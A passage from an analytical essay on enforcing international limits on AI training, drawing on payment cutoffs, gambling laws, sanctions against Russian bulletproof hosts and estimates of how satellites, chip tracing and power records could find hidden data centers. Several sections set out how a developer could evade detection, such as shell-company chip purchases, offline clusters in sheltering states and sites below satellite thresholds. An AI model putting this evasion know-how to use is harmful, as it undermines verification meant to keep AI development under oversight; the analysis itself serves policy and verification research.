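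Sellers also disguised what they sold. Every card payment carries a code for the type of business. In 2010 nearly 90 percent of pharmacy payments had the right code, but by mid-2012 about 70 percent had a false one, such as the code for cosmetics or groceries. One software seller ran its sales through the account of a Spanish car-rental agency. Many banks closed such accounts as soon as they learned of them, even without a complaint from a brand owner. Levchenko and his colleagues had proposed that American banks refuse certain payments, but false codes would have made those payments harder to identify.

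By 2016 some companies had made a business of getting around the complaints. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) described middlemen who processed card payments for sellers of counterfeit goods and had become essential to the sellers' profits. A later study by McCoy and other colleagues found that such middlemen set up shell companies, opened bank accounts in the companies' names and tried to block test buyers. McCoy still thought payments were the best target, according to APWG's *New York University Scientists Trace Cybercrime Banking Networks*, because a fake company with a bank account costs far more to replace than a website. Sellers could nonetheless get the use of bank accounts through middlemen, much as MaxiDed's merchants provided servers.

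### Offshore gambling

Casinos and poker sites, the kind of business that made up most of HavenCo's customers, faced a similar but larger effort to cut off their payments. On October 13, 2006, President George W. Bush signed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act. PBS's *President Signs Bill Aimed at Limiting Online Gambling* (2006) described its purpose as outlawing financial transfers to overseas casinos. The act made it a crime for a gambling business to accept payment for unlawful online bets and required regulators to write rules for banks.

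Listed gambling companies lost an estimated €6 billion in value when markets opened after the vote in Congress, before the president had signed the bill, according to The Irish Times' *Bill hits gaming sector for €6bn*. Card Player, a poker magazine, reported that shares in PartyGaming, which owned the poker site PartyPoker, fell from 107 pence to 45. Shares in NETeller, which moved money for gamblers, fell from 345 pence to 140. Investors evidently thought the law would hurt the payment company about as badly as the poker company.

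PartyGaming stopped taking American bets when the law took effect. Its accounts show revenue of $1.1 billion in 2006, of which only $325 million came from customers outside the United States. Its total revenue fell 57 percent the next year, according to Card Player's *PartyGaming Annual Results Show Strong Growth*. PartyGaming's *Annual report 2007* shows that its revenue elsewhere grew 41 percent to $457.8 million. This growth replaced only about a sixth of the American revenue it had lost. Its rival 888 had relied on the United States for 55 percent of its business, according to 888's *Final Results* for 2006. Marketing Week's *Twelve months on* reported that Sportingbet lost 95 percent of its profit almost overnight. All three companies survived by selling to other countries.

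The effect on gambling itself is harder to judge. *Online Poker Playing Halved in October* (2006), a Harvard blog post, cites an estimate by the ratings company Nielsen that traffic to the ten biggest gambling sites fell 56 percent that month. PartyPoker's users dropped from 7.5 million to 2.5 million. But the blogger expected many players to move to PokerStars and Full Tilt, private companies that still accepted Americans. Both did so until April 2011, when American prosecutors charged their founders with crimes that included deceiving banks about the payments.

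PartyPoker and the payment processor FirePay left on the day of the signing, before regulators had written any rules for banks. I. Nelson Rose, an American law professor, was puzzled by the rush to leave, because he thought the act should have added little to an operator's legal worries (Rose 2006). *The Real-World Impact Of The New Internet Gambling Act*, on his website, predicted that the rules for banks would have almost no effect on the average player. The collapse of October 2006 is therefore good evidence that a new criminal law can frighten companies with public shareholders, but weak evidence about the effect of blocking payments. An AI company listed on a stock exchange might give up a forbidden training run for the same reason, but a private company or a government would have less to fear from investors.

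Antigua and Barbuda, which licensed many gambling sites, had challenged earlier American restrictions at the World Trade Organization and won in 2005. Arbitrators later allowed it to retaliate by suspending up to $21 million a year in American intellectual property rights, but the United States kept its market closed.

### Does cryptocurrency remove the bank?

Much of this evidence dates from before criminals could easily use cryptocurrency. A customer can send bitcoin straight to the seller's address, and a worldwide network of computers records the transfer. The seller needs no acquiring bank, so a brand owner has nobody to complain to. The customer cannot reverse the payment, so the seller doesn't need to leave a deposit for refunds.

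In 2011 and 2012, some of the software sellers tried bitcoin after they lost their card accounts, but McCoy and colleagues reported that by all accounts it failed. Few people looking for a cheap copy of a program would have owned any bitcoin.

A better test came in 2015 with vDOS, a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. *Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, analyzes its leaked database, which covered two years, 915,000 attacks and about $597,000 in revenue. Researchers had posed as customers to identify the PayPal accounts of vDOS and similar services, and PayPal began closing the accounts and seizing the money in them. According to a summary of the results on KrebsOnSecurity (2017), a site run by the reporter who had investigated McColo, vDOS's PayPal income in August 2015 fell by $12,458, or 44 percent, from its average over the previous five months. Its bitcoin income rose by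 $6,360, making up about half of the loss.

vDOS then tried other companies that could process cards. These brought in $18,167 in September, but they kept dropping vDOS, probably because they had found out what it sold. By the next June they brought in only $1,700, and in July customers paid entirely in bitcoin. Total revenue had fallen from more than $42,000 a month to just over $20,000, and the number of attacks had fallen by about 40 percent. Most of the customers who had used PayPal never came back.

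An anonymous commenter on the site objected that PayPal had been seizing such accounts for years, so the owners had never received much of the $42,000 and might have kept more once everyone paid in bitcoin. The commenter offered no evidence, but the objection is reasonable, since a record of what customers paid does not show how much the owners withdrew. However, it does not explain the fall in attacks, and the service had lost customers whatever happened to its profits. The service cost very little to run and stayed in business until police arrested its alleged owners in September 2016.

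MaxiDed had less trouble switching to bitcoin, which eventually made up much of its revenue. According to Noroozian and colleagues, its big shift to bitcoin came at the end of 2013, well before PayPal became difficult for it to use in 2015. People who rented servers for abuse had more reason to learn how to use bitcoin than people who bought cheap software. The timing also matters, because bitcoin was much easier to buy in 2017 than in 2011. The two explanations can't be separated using these cases, but both suggest that cryptocurrency now protects a business with professional customers better than one that sells to the public.

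Unlike cash, bitcoin and many similar currencies keep a permanent public record of every transfer, so investigators who work out which addresses belong to a host can see who pays it. Kapko (2026) reported in *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* that TRM Labs, a company that specializes in this kind of analysis, traced nearly 44 percent of the direct payments it could attribute to the bulletproof host Virtualine in 2026 to a single Russian drug market. Almost 13 percent came from a mixer, which pools many people's coins to hide where they came from, so the trail for those payments ended before it reached a customer.

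Tracing a payment does not stop it. In 2026 Virtualine received more money that TRM linked to crime than any other bulletproof host the company followed. To block payments, governments still need companies' help. Exchanges, which turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, can refuse coins from a known address, and the issuers of some dollar-linked tokens can freeze them. In March 2025 Tether, the largest such issuer, froze more than $25 million held by Garantex, a Russian exchange under Western sanctions. Garantex suspended its services, but its employees were soon running a successor under another name. An exchange in a country that ignores foreign requests can therefore handle payments for criminals, as Azerigazbank did for spammers. Cryptocurrency has moved the chokepoint from the seller's bank to the exchange, so the number of exchanges willing to serve criminals now matters as much as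 the number of willing banks once did.

### Buyers, investors and governments

All of these businesses depended on money from outside. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, argues that this is true of commercial cybercrime in general. People who rent out servers or hijacked computers can earn money from other criminals, but the whole trade depends on someone eventually taking money from buyers or victims, and it stops without that income.

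A forbidden training run might have no customers. A rich company could fund it from savings, or a government from its budget, and the developer would spend that money for months before having anything to sell. Investigators would have nothing to buy, so they could not use the test purchases that exposed the spammers' banks and would have to look at what the developer bought instead.

Chips would be the purchase most exposed to a payment cutoff. If an advanced chip costs $25,000, then 10,000 of them cost $250 million, and few sellers could supply that many. A bank asked to send that much abroad has good reason to find out what it is for. But the developer could split the order among shell companies, much as the middlemen did for counterfeit sellers. Unlike a pharmacy, which needed an open account for every new sale, the developer would need to succeed only once, because closing its account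 later wouldn't take away the chips.

Payments for electricity would be harder to block from abroad. The developer would probably buy power from a local utility, in local currency and through a local bank. If the host government approved of the project, foreign banks could do little about those payments, although they might delay imports of transformers and generators.

Card networks could still matter to a company that planned to sell access to the finished model. If the company expected the networks to refuse its customers' payments, it would have less reason to train the model. The threat of refused payments would not deter a government that wanted the model for its own army or intelligence service.

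## Sanctions, indictments and seizures in 2025 and 2026

German police could raid CyberBunker because its bunker was in Germany. Many hosts that serve ransomware gangs, which lock victims' files and demand payment, belong to people in Russia, and Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens. In *Sanctioning Key Infrastructure Enabling Russia-Based Ransomware Attacks*, US State Department spokesperson Tammy Bruce (2025) accused Russia of offering cybercriminals "safe harbor". Western governments can rarely arrest these hosts' owners, so they have sanctioned the hosts and seized whatever servers and domain names they could reach.

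### What a listing does

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the main American sanctions list, which names people and companies with whom others may not do business. On July 1, 2025, OFAC added Aeza Group, a host in St. Petersburg. The Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* explains the consequences. Americans may not pay Aeza, sell it anything or buy anything from it, and they must freeze and report any of its property they hold. The freeze automatically extends to any company in which listed persons together own at least half. OFAC can impose civil penalties even on people who break the rules unknowingly.

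Banks face the greatest risk because the ban covers payments that only pass through the United States, as many dollar transfers between foreign banks do. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) also attaches a "secondary sanctions risk" to one of Aeza's owners, which means the United States may punish foreigners who deal with him.

Upstream providers disconnected hosts voluntarily in 2008, but a sanctions listing legally requires American providers to do so. Address registries have to comply too. RIPE NCC, which issues IP addresses in Europe, Russia and the Middle East, is based in Amsterdam and must obey EU sanctions, so an EU listing can stop a host from transferring its address blocks as long as they are still registered in the listed company's name. Law-abiding customers have to leave, while criminals have less reason to care about one more prohibition, although they may worry that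 investigators are watching the host.

These measures do not bind Russian banks, power companies or telecom carriers. The companies that the United States sanctioned in November 2025 include Data Center Kirishi, named after a town near St. Petersburg. Sanctions can make it harder for such a company to buy foreign equipment, but they cannot shut down machines already in place.

| Date | Host | Action | What followed |
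|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Zservers | US, British and Australian sanctions | Dutch police seized 127 servers the same week |
| May 2025 | Stark Industries | EU sanctions | New name and owner on paper, then two arrests and the seizure of over 800 servers a year later |
| July 2025 | Aeza | US sanctions | Addresses moved to a British front company, which was itself sanctioned in November |
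| November 2025 | Media Land | US, British and Australian sanctions | Owner under house arrest in Moscow by April 2026; EU sanctions and an unsealed US indictment in July |
| October 2026 | Virtualine | Seizure of its domain name | At least one illegal site still online when officials announced the seizure |

### New names for old networks

Aeza reorganized within three weeks of the American listing. According to the security company Silent Push, a British company called Hypercore received a new autonomous system number on July 10, nine days after the listing. On July 20, some of Aeza's address ranges began to move to Hypercore's network. Public routing data independently show that both networks had announced the same block of 256 addresses.

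On November 19 the United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore. The Record's *US, allies sanction Russian bulletproof hosting services for ransomware support* reports that the sanctions also covered Aeza's new director and front companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan. The governments took four months to sanction a company that took days to set up. Four months could be long enough for a developer to finish a forbidden training run on rented computers.

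Stark Industries started moving before its listing. Two Moldovan brothers, Iurie and Ivan Neculiti, had set it up in Britain in February 2022, two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It became a base for NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that floods European websites with traffic to knock them offline. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* reconstructs the move from the address registry's records:

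- On April 13, 2025, most of the address blocks that Stark used in Russia went to UFO Hosting, a Russian company less than two months old.
- On May 8 the Moldovan service of Radio Free Europe reported, from a leaked EU document, that the brothers were about to be sanctioned.
- On May 13 a company called PQ Hosting Plus opened an account with the registry, and by May 16 it held Stark's autonomous system number.
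- On May 20 the EU sanctioned Stark and both brothers.
- On May 29 Stark's parent company, PQ.Hosting, announced that it had ceased to exist and had transferred everything to a new business, THE.Hosting. The legal entity behind the new name was WorkTitans, a Dutch company whose website described a recruitment agency.

The EU's decision mentioned PQ.Hosting several times but did not sanction it. Recorded Future considers this a possible critical gap and judged the sanctions "largely ineffective". It sells threat intelligence, so it has some interest in describing threats as persistent, but anyone can check the transfers in the registry's public records.

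Those records cannot show whether criminals followed the servers to their new owner. A reader who runs servers commented under KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) that malicious traffic from Stark's network had fallen sharply and had mostly reappeared at unrelated hosts, not at Stark's successors. The reader guessed that customers had been scared off. This is one anonymous person's experience, and findings later that year by the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* suggest otherwise. It identified WorkTitans and its connectivity provider, MIRhosting, as the networks used most in attacks on Danish government bodies in November 2025. MIRhosting disputes this.

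### Servers within reach

Russian hosts often keep many of their servers outside Russia. Attackers like the Netherlands because it has fast connections and some of Europe's largest internet exchanges. Cian Heasley, a British security consultant quoted in The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe* (2026), said that Russian hackers rely on Western hardware more than they like to admit.

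On February 11, 2025, the UK government announced in *New UK sanctions target Russian cybercrime network* that it had sanctioned the host Zservers, six of its employees and its British front company, XHOST. The government argued that action against one host can disrupt hundreds or thousands of criminals at once. Australia also sanctioned Zservers, because criminals had used it to store and release data stolen from Medibank, a health insurer. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), these were Australia's first cyber sanctions against an organization. Dutch police took 127 of Zservers's machines that week, Martin (2026) notes in *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*. Zservers's later activity is less well documented than that of Aeza and Stark.

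Dutch authorities took a year to act against Stark's successor. In September 2025 KrebsOnSecurity reported that employees of MIRhosting, which had long supplied Stark, appeared to be running both THE.Hosting and WorkTitans. In May 2026 the Dutch financial crime agency, FIOD, arrested the director of WorkTitans and the head of MIRhosting. The Record's *Dutch authorities arrest men suspected of providing infrastructure for Russian cyber operations* (2026) reports that more than 800 servers were seized.

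webhosting.today (2026) reports that researchers had matched technical fingerprints across Stark's old network and the new one and concluded that the hardware was the same. Such fingerprints record how a machine opens a connection. Different machines with the same software can share one, so the match is better evidence when combined with the address transfers than it would be alone.

The charge is a direct result of the EU listing, which did little to interrupt Stark's business in the summer of 2025 but made it much easier to prosecute in 2026. Willkie's *Dutch authorities arrest two men suspected of violating Russia sanctions* (2026) explains that FIOD suspects the men of making economic resources available to sanctioned entities, which Dutch law forbids. At CyberBunker's trial, prosecutors failed to prove that the defendants knew about particular crimes on particular servers, but in a sanctions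 case prosecutors can concentrate on whom the defendants served.

Neither company has been proven guilty. The head of MIRhosting says he stopped working with the Neculitis once the EU sanctioned them. MIRhosting says it gave WorkTitans only space, power and a network connection and could not see what was on the servers. It has also published a review of its traffic for October and November 2025, reporting that all 4,468 suspected attacks it detected were aimed at addresses on its network and none came from it. Nobody has independently verified the review. Even if it is accurate, it answers only the newspaper's claim about attacks and does not show whether the Neculitis were still the real customers.

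The Next Web infers from the seizure of 800 servers that NoName057(16) had rebuilt quickly after a police operation took down 100 of its servers in July 2025. That comparison is weak because the 800 servers belonged to a hosting business and probably served many other customers too.

Police could seize these servers because the hosts wanted them near their targets and on fast Western networks. A training run needs neither, so a developer could put the whole cluster inside the sheltering country, where foreign police could not seize it.

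### How far Russia's protection extends

Media Land belongs to Alexander Volosovik, known on criminal forums as Yalishanda. In December 2024 a grand jury in Ohio indicted him, two colleagues, Media Land and its sister company ML.Cloud, but prosecutors kept the charges secret until July 14, 2026. The US Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes* alleges that criminals using the two hosts targeted 42 victims in 21 states, including banks, schools and hospitals, and caused more than $62 million in losses.

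A secret indictment can help police catch a defendant who travels to a country that will extradite him. These defendants had good reason to stay in Russia after November 2025, when the United States, Britain and Australia publicly sanctioned Media Land and its leaders. When the indictment was unsealed, the State Department offered up to $10 million for information about the three defendants' links to foreign governments. The case may never reach a jury unless they leave Russia or Russia hands them over.

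Britain's National Crime Agency, in *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies*, predicted that the sanctions would make it harder for criminals to launch attacks and profit from them. Volosovik's service broke down five months later, but the most likely cause was a Russian criminal case against him. In late April 2026, a customer complained on Exploit, a cybercrime forum, that the service had been offline for days, and the forum banned Volosovik. Intel 471 then found a Russian court record, dated April 30, showing that he was appealing against house arrest in a Moscow payment fraud case.

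Something similar had happened at Aeza, where Russian police arrested two of the three main owners before the American listing for hosting BlackSprut, a Russian online drug market. The third was running the company in their absence. Nothing published about either case suggests that Russia was acting for foreign victims. It seems to have tolerated these hosts while they helped criminals attack other countries, and to have acted against the owners when it suspected them of crimes that mattered at home. An AI developer sheltered by such a government would depend on its goodwill as much as HavenCo depended on Sealand's.

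Intel 471's data also allow a rare comparison of Volosovik's business before and after his arrest. He sold a fast-flux service, which keeps changing the machine a domain name points to, so blocking one address achieves little. Intel 471 identified 2,240 customer domains that were active in April, behind 179 addresses rented from 19 hosting companies. In June, 1,439 of them were still active, and 1,156 of those still pointed to machines that Intel 471 attributed to Volosovik.

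Intel 471 emphasizes that this is 80 percent of the surviving domains. It is only 52 percent of the original 2,240, which makes the disruption look larger. But phishing sites, which imitate banks and other companies to steal passwords, often disappear within weeks anyway, so some of the 36 percent that went inactive would have done so without any arrest. Intel 471 had no comparison group of similar domains at other hosts. At least half of the domains kept working for weeks after the owner lost control or stopped answering customers. An associate may have taken over, or the machines may have kept running on their own.

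### A domain without its servers

On October 27, 2026, American officials announced they had seized virtualine.net, the website of the bulletproof host Virtualine. A court can order such a seizure without Russia's help because an American company runs the registry for names ending in ".net". A police notice replaced the page where customers found and paid for Virtualine's services. The seizure did not disconnect the customers' own sites, which have separate domain names and run on servers that may be anywhere.

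The US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026) describes a forum that sold sexual images of children and adults. Virtualine had kept the forum online despite notices from German, Canadian and Australian police, and had helped it build a second site to store the images. The department said Virtualine was still hosting the second site on the day of the announcement. It did not name or charge the operators. TRM Labs, the company that traced Virtualine's payments, cautioned in Kapko's report that a domain seizure does not establish that an operator has stopped working.

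In March 2026 Virtualine advertised an "additional protection plan" for customers who were the subject of an official police request. Virtualine would move the customer's server to a shell company with no visible link to Virtualine, then switch the server back on. Aeza and Stark had used the same method to protect themselves.

### Did the market shrink?

In its August 2026 report, Intel 471 concluded that enforcement had weakened an older generation of hosts and that a more fragmented market was replacing them. Volosovik was under house arrest. Another veteran, ccweb, appeared to have changed its infrastructure and stopped advertising openly in the summer of 2025, although no enforcement action had targeted it directly. Newcomers such as reming, which charged $80 per domain and promised better uptime than its rivals, were selling similar services.

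Intel 471 sells threat intelligence, so a market full of unfamiliar new hosts is good for its business. Its evidence for fragmentation is also weaker than its evidence about Volosovik's domains. It highlights three newcomers but gives no market shares. It believes two of them have some connection with Volosovik, reming as his alleged reseller and fluxy through some shared infrastructure. If they inherited his machines and customers, they may be surviving parts of his business rather than new competitors.

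Independent confirmation is scarce. Martin's account of the wider crackdown cites Intel 471 on the crackdown's long-term effects. Silent Push, Recorded Future and TRM Labs sell related services, and Recorded Future owns The Record. No academic study seems to have compared crime before and after these sanctions, as Clayton did with spam before and after the McColo shutdown. The registry records, routing data and governments' follow-up listings show that hosts changed their names and kept operating, but not whether the total amount of crime on bulletproof servers rose or fell.

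Virtualine received almost a fifth of the criminal money that TRM saw going to bulletproof hosts in 2026. This suggests that one seller can still be quite large, but judging whether the market has fragmented would require the same figure for earlier years.

Where customers go may matter as much as how many hosts there are. Of the 283 active domains that had left Volosovik's known machines by June, 84 had moved to Cloudflare, a large American company that protects websites and speeds them up. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued a guide for internet providers alongside the November 2025 sanctions, partly to push criminals toward legitimate companies that answer complaints. By that standard, the moves to Cloudflare were a partial success. But Cloudflare can relay traffic to a server it does not own and hide that server's address, so some of these sites may have stayed on the same machines.

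Governments are also adding other suppliers to their sanctions lists. In July 2026 the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans* announced sanctions on First VPN Service, which sold ransomware gangs a way to hide their locations, and on a man who sold tools for disguising malware. Intel 471 expects lasting results only if authorities also disrupt the hosts' upstream suppliers, domain registrations and payments. It argues that removing an operator without these steps mostly sends its customers to another.

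### The same power used on an activist host

Sanctions need no trial, so governments can use them against people they cannot arrest, and no court has to examine the accusation before an asset freeze takes effect. Whittaker (2026), a security journalist, describes the case of Autistici/Inventati, an Italian web and e-mail host popular with left-wing activists, in *It sure looks like the Trump administration is weaponizing sanctions*. The United States designated the host a terrorist organization in late summer 2026. The government said it did so because the host supported antifa, the anti-fascist movement, which the Trump administration had declared a terrorist threat.

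Within days the host lost access to its donations and its ".org" domain name. Its Italian bank froze its account. The bank condemned the sanctions as political but said that refusing could have endangered the bank itself. On September 6, Autistici/Inventati announced that it was closing after about 25 years, although there had been no raid, arrest or court order. Thousands of websites went offline as a result.

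A government could reply that terrorist groups need communications and money, and that a public hearing would give their suppliers time to move both, as the Neculitis did when their listing leaked. This is a reason to freeze assets quickly, but not a reason to prevent a court from reviewing the evidence soon afterward. A listed organization can ask OFAC to remove it, but a small host may have closed by the time it gets an answer. By contrast, Pricewert's innocent customers could write to a judge, and a receiver returned their data.

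The listing closed Autistici/Inventati far faster than similar listings disrupted Aeza or Stark. The Italian host worked under a known name, relied on donors and an ordinary bank, and had no shell companies ready to take over its operations. Most private AI developers are in the same position, so sanctions could probably stop them too, whether or not they had broken a training limit.

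## Engineering estimates of how well a large training site could hide

Raids, sanctions and disconnections all require an identified target. Bulletproof hosts were fairly easy to identify because they advertised for customers and their machines sent spam and attacks across the internet. A training site would do neither, so investigators would have to find it by other means. With no treaty in force, nobody has yet had to search for a site that was breaking one. The evidence on how well a site could hide therefore comes from engineering estimates and from attempts to find data centers whose owners were not hiding them.

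### Chips, time and power

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, ten times the strictest proposed ban. The time needed is

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second per chip)

10,000 H100s running at 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each do 4 × 10^18 operations a second together. The run therefore takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes.

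| Size of run | 1,000 chips (1 to 1.5 MW) | 10,000 chips (10 to 15 MW) | 100,000 chips (100 to 150 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8 years | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

A developer willing to train for longer can use a smaller site. With only 1,000 chips, it could still exceed 10^25 FLOP in under ten months. Training for longer helps much less against a limit of 10^27 FLOP, because 10,000 chips would need eight years to reach it and would be obsolete long before then. An evader would need closer to 100,000 chips.

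A hidden site might get fewer useful operations from each chip, because the people running it could not easily call in outside engineers. Halving the useful operations per chip would double all the times in the table.

Estimates of the power needed per chip also differ. Koopmanschap and Barten, who compared the treaty proposals, allow about 1 kW per H100, or 10 MW for 10,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW (1.2 kW each), roughly what 5,500 American homes use. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, allow about 150 MW for 100,000 chips (1.5 kW each), because they include the switches and other equipment that connect the chips.

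A 10 MW site would use about 7 million kilowatt-hours in 29 days. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to $700,000, far less than the roughly $250 million the chips might cost. Electricity matters to investigators mainly because nearly all of it turns into heat, which the site has to get rid of.

### Why cutting the connection would not stop a run

Training produces heavy network traffic, but nearly all of it stays inside the site. At each step, the chips process different pieces of text and calculate corrections to the model's parameters. They then have to combine these corrections, usually within seconds, before the next step can begin. For a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, a full set of corrections is 140 gigabytes. Sending that over a 1 Gbit/s internet line would take almost 19 minutes, so developers put the chips close together and join them with links hundreds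 of times faster. Researchers are trying to reduce this traffic so that distant sites can share a training run.

Nobody outside sees these exchanges. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a training site's outside traffic as modest and intermittent, consisting of downloads of data and software and uploads of saved copies of the model. The operators can do without even this traffic. The 15 trillion tokens in the earlier example come to about 60 terabytes of text, at four characters a token, and would fit on a few hard drives. If an upstream provider disconnected the site during a run, remote staff would lose access, but the chips could keep training the model.

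The finished model is smaller still. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Sending it would take about 4.4 hours at 1 Gbit/s, or about four years over the 128 kbit/s satellite terminal that HavenCo started with. Somebody could instead carry it off the platform on a single drive in an afternoon.

Selling access to the model requires a connection, but not necessarily a fast one. Text is so compact that even HavenCo's link could carry about 4,000 tokens a second, enough to answer 80 customers at once at 50 tokens a second each. The developer would still depend on the kinds of network and payment companies that bulletproof hosts kept losing, but could first put the model on computers in another country. Cutting off those computers would reduce the developer's income without undoing the training.

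### What satellites can recognize

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if their owners make no effort to hide them. (One H100-equivalent is the AI computing power of one H100 chip.) Smaller sites are much harder to detect.

Part of the evidence is a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to identify data centers in satellite images. It recognized every data center in its test sample with a capacity above 10 MW and missed all four below. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, so the test did not cover sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the real detection limit could be well below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure is based on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

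Their other argument is physical and does not depend on Clymer's sample. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square meters, but removing its 10 MW of heat usually takes rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a small building with a big cooling plant looks odd. A site with 1,000 chips can use the sort of air-cooled chiller found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A 100-chip site fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

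Cooling equipment can also reveal how much computing a site does. Epoch AI, a research institute that maps large AI data centers, looks for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Its *Methodology* describes a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, with seven cooling towers. From the number and width of the fans, the researchers estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit document implied. In other cases where they had a reference value, their estimates of the power drawn by computing equipment were between 77 and 118 percent of it, although they had tuned their model partly on the same data.

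The method also works in countries that publish less. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and draws 170 MW. The estimate is based on satellite images, what is known about Huawei's chips, and company disclosures, which a hidden site would not issue.

A large site can lack the most useful visual clue, obvious outdoor fans, without anyone meaning to hide it. Amazon's standard data center has no such fans, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

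Recognizing a data center in a picture is much easier than finding it. Epoch AI learns of most sites from news reports, company announcements, social media and existing databases, and then studies the images. Its researchers warn that they may be missing many sites below 100 MW, a size ten times Koopmanschap and Barten's limit. As of December 3, 2026, they estimated that their database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. They were not trying to list every site, and a government could afford far more images, but it would also have to deal with false alarms. If a program wrongly flagged 1 percent of ordinary buildings, searching a million of them would produce 10,000 false alarms.

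The 10,000-chip limit will also shift as chips improve, because satellites detect cooling equipment, and newer chips do more computing for the same heat. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia draws about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole Omaha site at 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, or 1.2 kilowatts each. By late 2028, Epoch expects the site to have 904,000 on 395 MW, or 0.44 kilowatts each. A 10 MW site with Huawei's mix of chips would thus hold about 4,800 H100-equivalents, while one with Google's expected 2028 mix would hold about 23,000. The parties to a treaty that relied on satellites would have to keep lowering the amount of power that counted as suspicious, or keep the most efficient chips away from potential evaders.

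The discussion above assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They call concealment under-investigated, and it is the weakest part of their analysis. They have no example of a hidden AI site, either detected or missed, so "cannot be ruled out" mostly reflects a lack of evidence and does not mean that such sites are likely.

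Even so, the range matters for the choice of limit. The 1,000 chips that could break a ban at 10^24 FLOP are far too few for satellites to detect reliably, whereas breaking a ban at 10^27 FLOP would take a site at the top of the range most of a year. Looser limits are therefore easier to enforce by satellite, but they also permit more powerful models.

A hidden run would probably be small by the standards of the open industry. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that if trends held, the largest run would use computing power equal to about 2.5 million H100s within two years. A hidden site with 100,000 would have 4 percent of that. But if a treaty stopped everyone else, 4 percent could be enough to take the lead, especially since better training methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability.

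### Following the chips

Investigators could trace chips instead of looking for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, or 78 percent, to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

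This bound is very loose. A million chips would be enough for 100 sites of 10,000, but many of the unaccounted chips are probably scattered among universities, start-ups and small cloud companies. If so, the largest hidden cluster would have far fewer than a million chips. Ownership records also don't show where a chip is. At the time of these figures, the institute had traced only 15 percent of the chips to specific buildings.

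Scher and Thiergart think verification should focus on chips, partly because a country could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips, and several such clusters might be able to share a training run. They add that over 80 percent of data center power goes to work unrelated to AI, so inspecting every large data center would waste effort and intrude on sensitive places such as classified government networks. Fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips, and inspectors could count the chips as they leave.

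If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would need to search only for chips sold before the treaty began. Koopmanschap and Barten consider such tracking feasible with today's supply chain, though past chip smuggling gives some reason to doubt this. Even perfect tracking from the first day of a treaty would not cover the 20 million existing chips, and an evader that expected a treaty could set some aside in advance.

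### Power bills, inspectors and informants

A utility could notice a customer that draws 10 MW steadily day and night, since most offices and shops use much less at night, but this pattern is also normal for aluminum smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. One estimate, probably an undercount, is that there are between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. A 1 MW site would also resemble large hotels and cold-storage warehouses.

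Scher and Thiergart consider power use a poor way to find clusters of around 5,000 chips. A host government could also refuse to share its utilities' records, or supply a site from generators that are not on the public grid. They note that at least 100 American naval reactors exist, each able to produce tens of megawatts or more. Power records are more useful when combined with satellite images. A plain warehouse that uses as much electricity as a small town is worth inspecting, and so is a building with a large cooling plant and no obvious industrial purpose.

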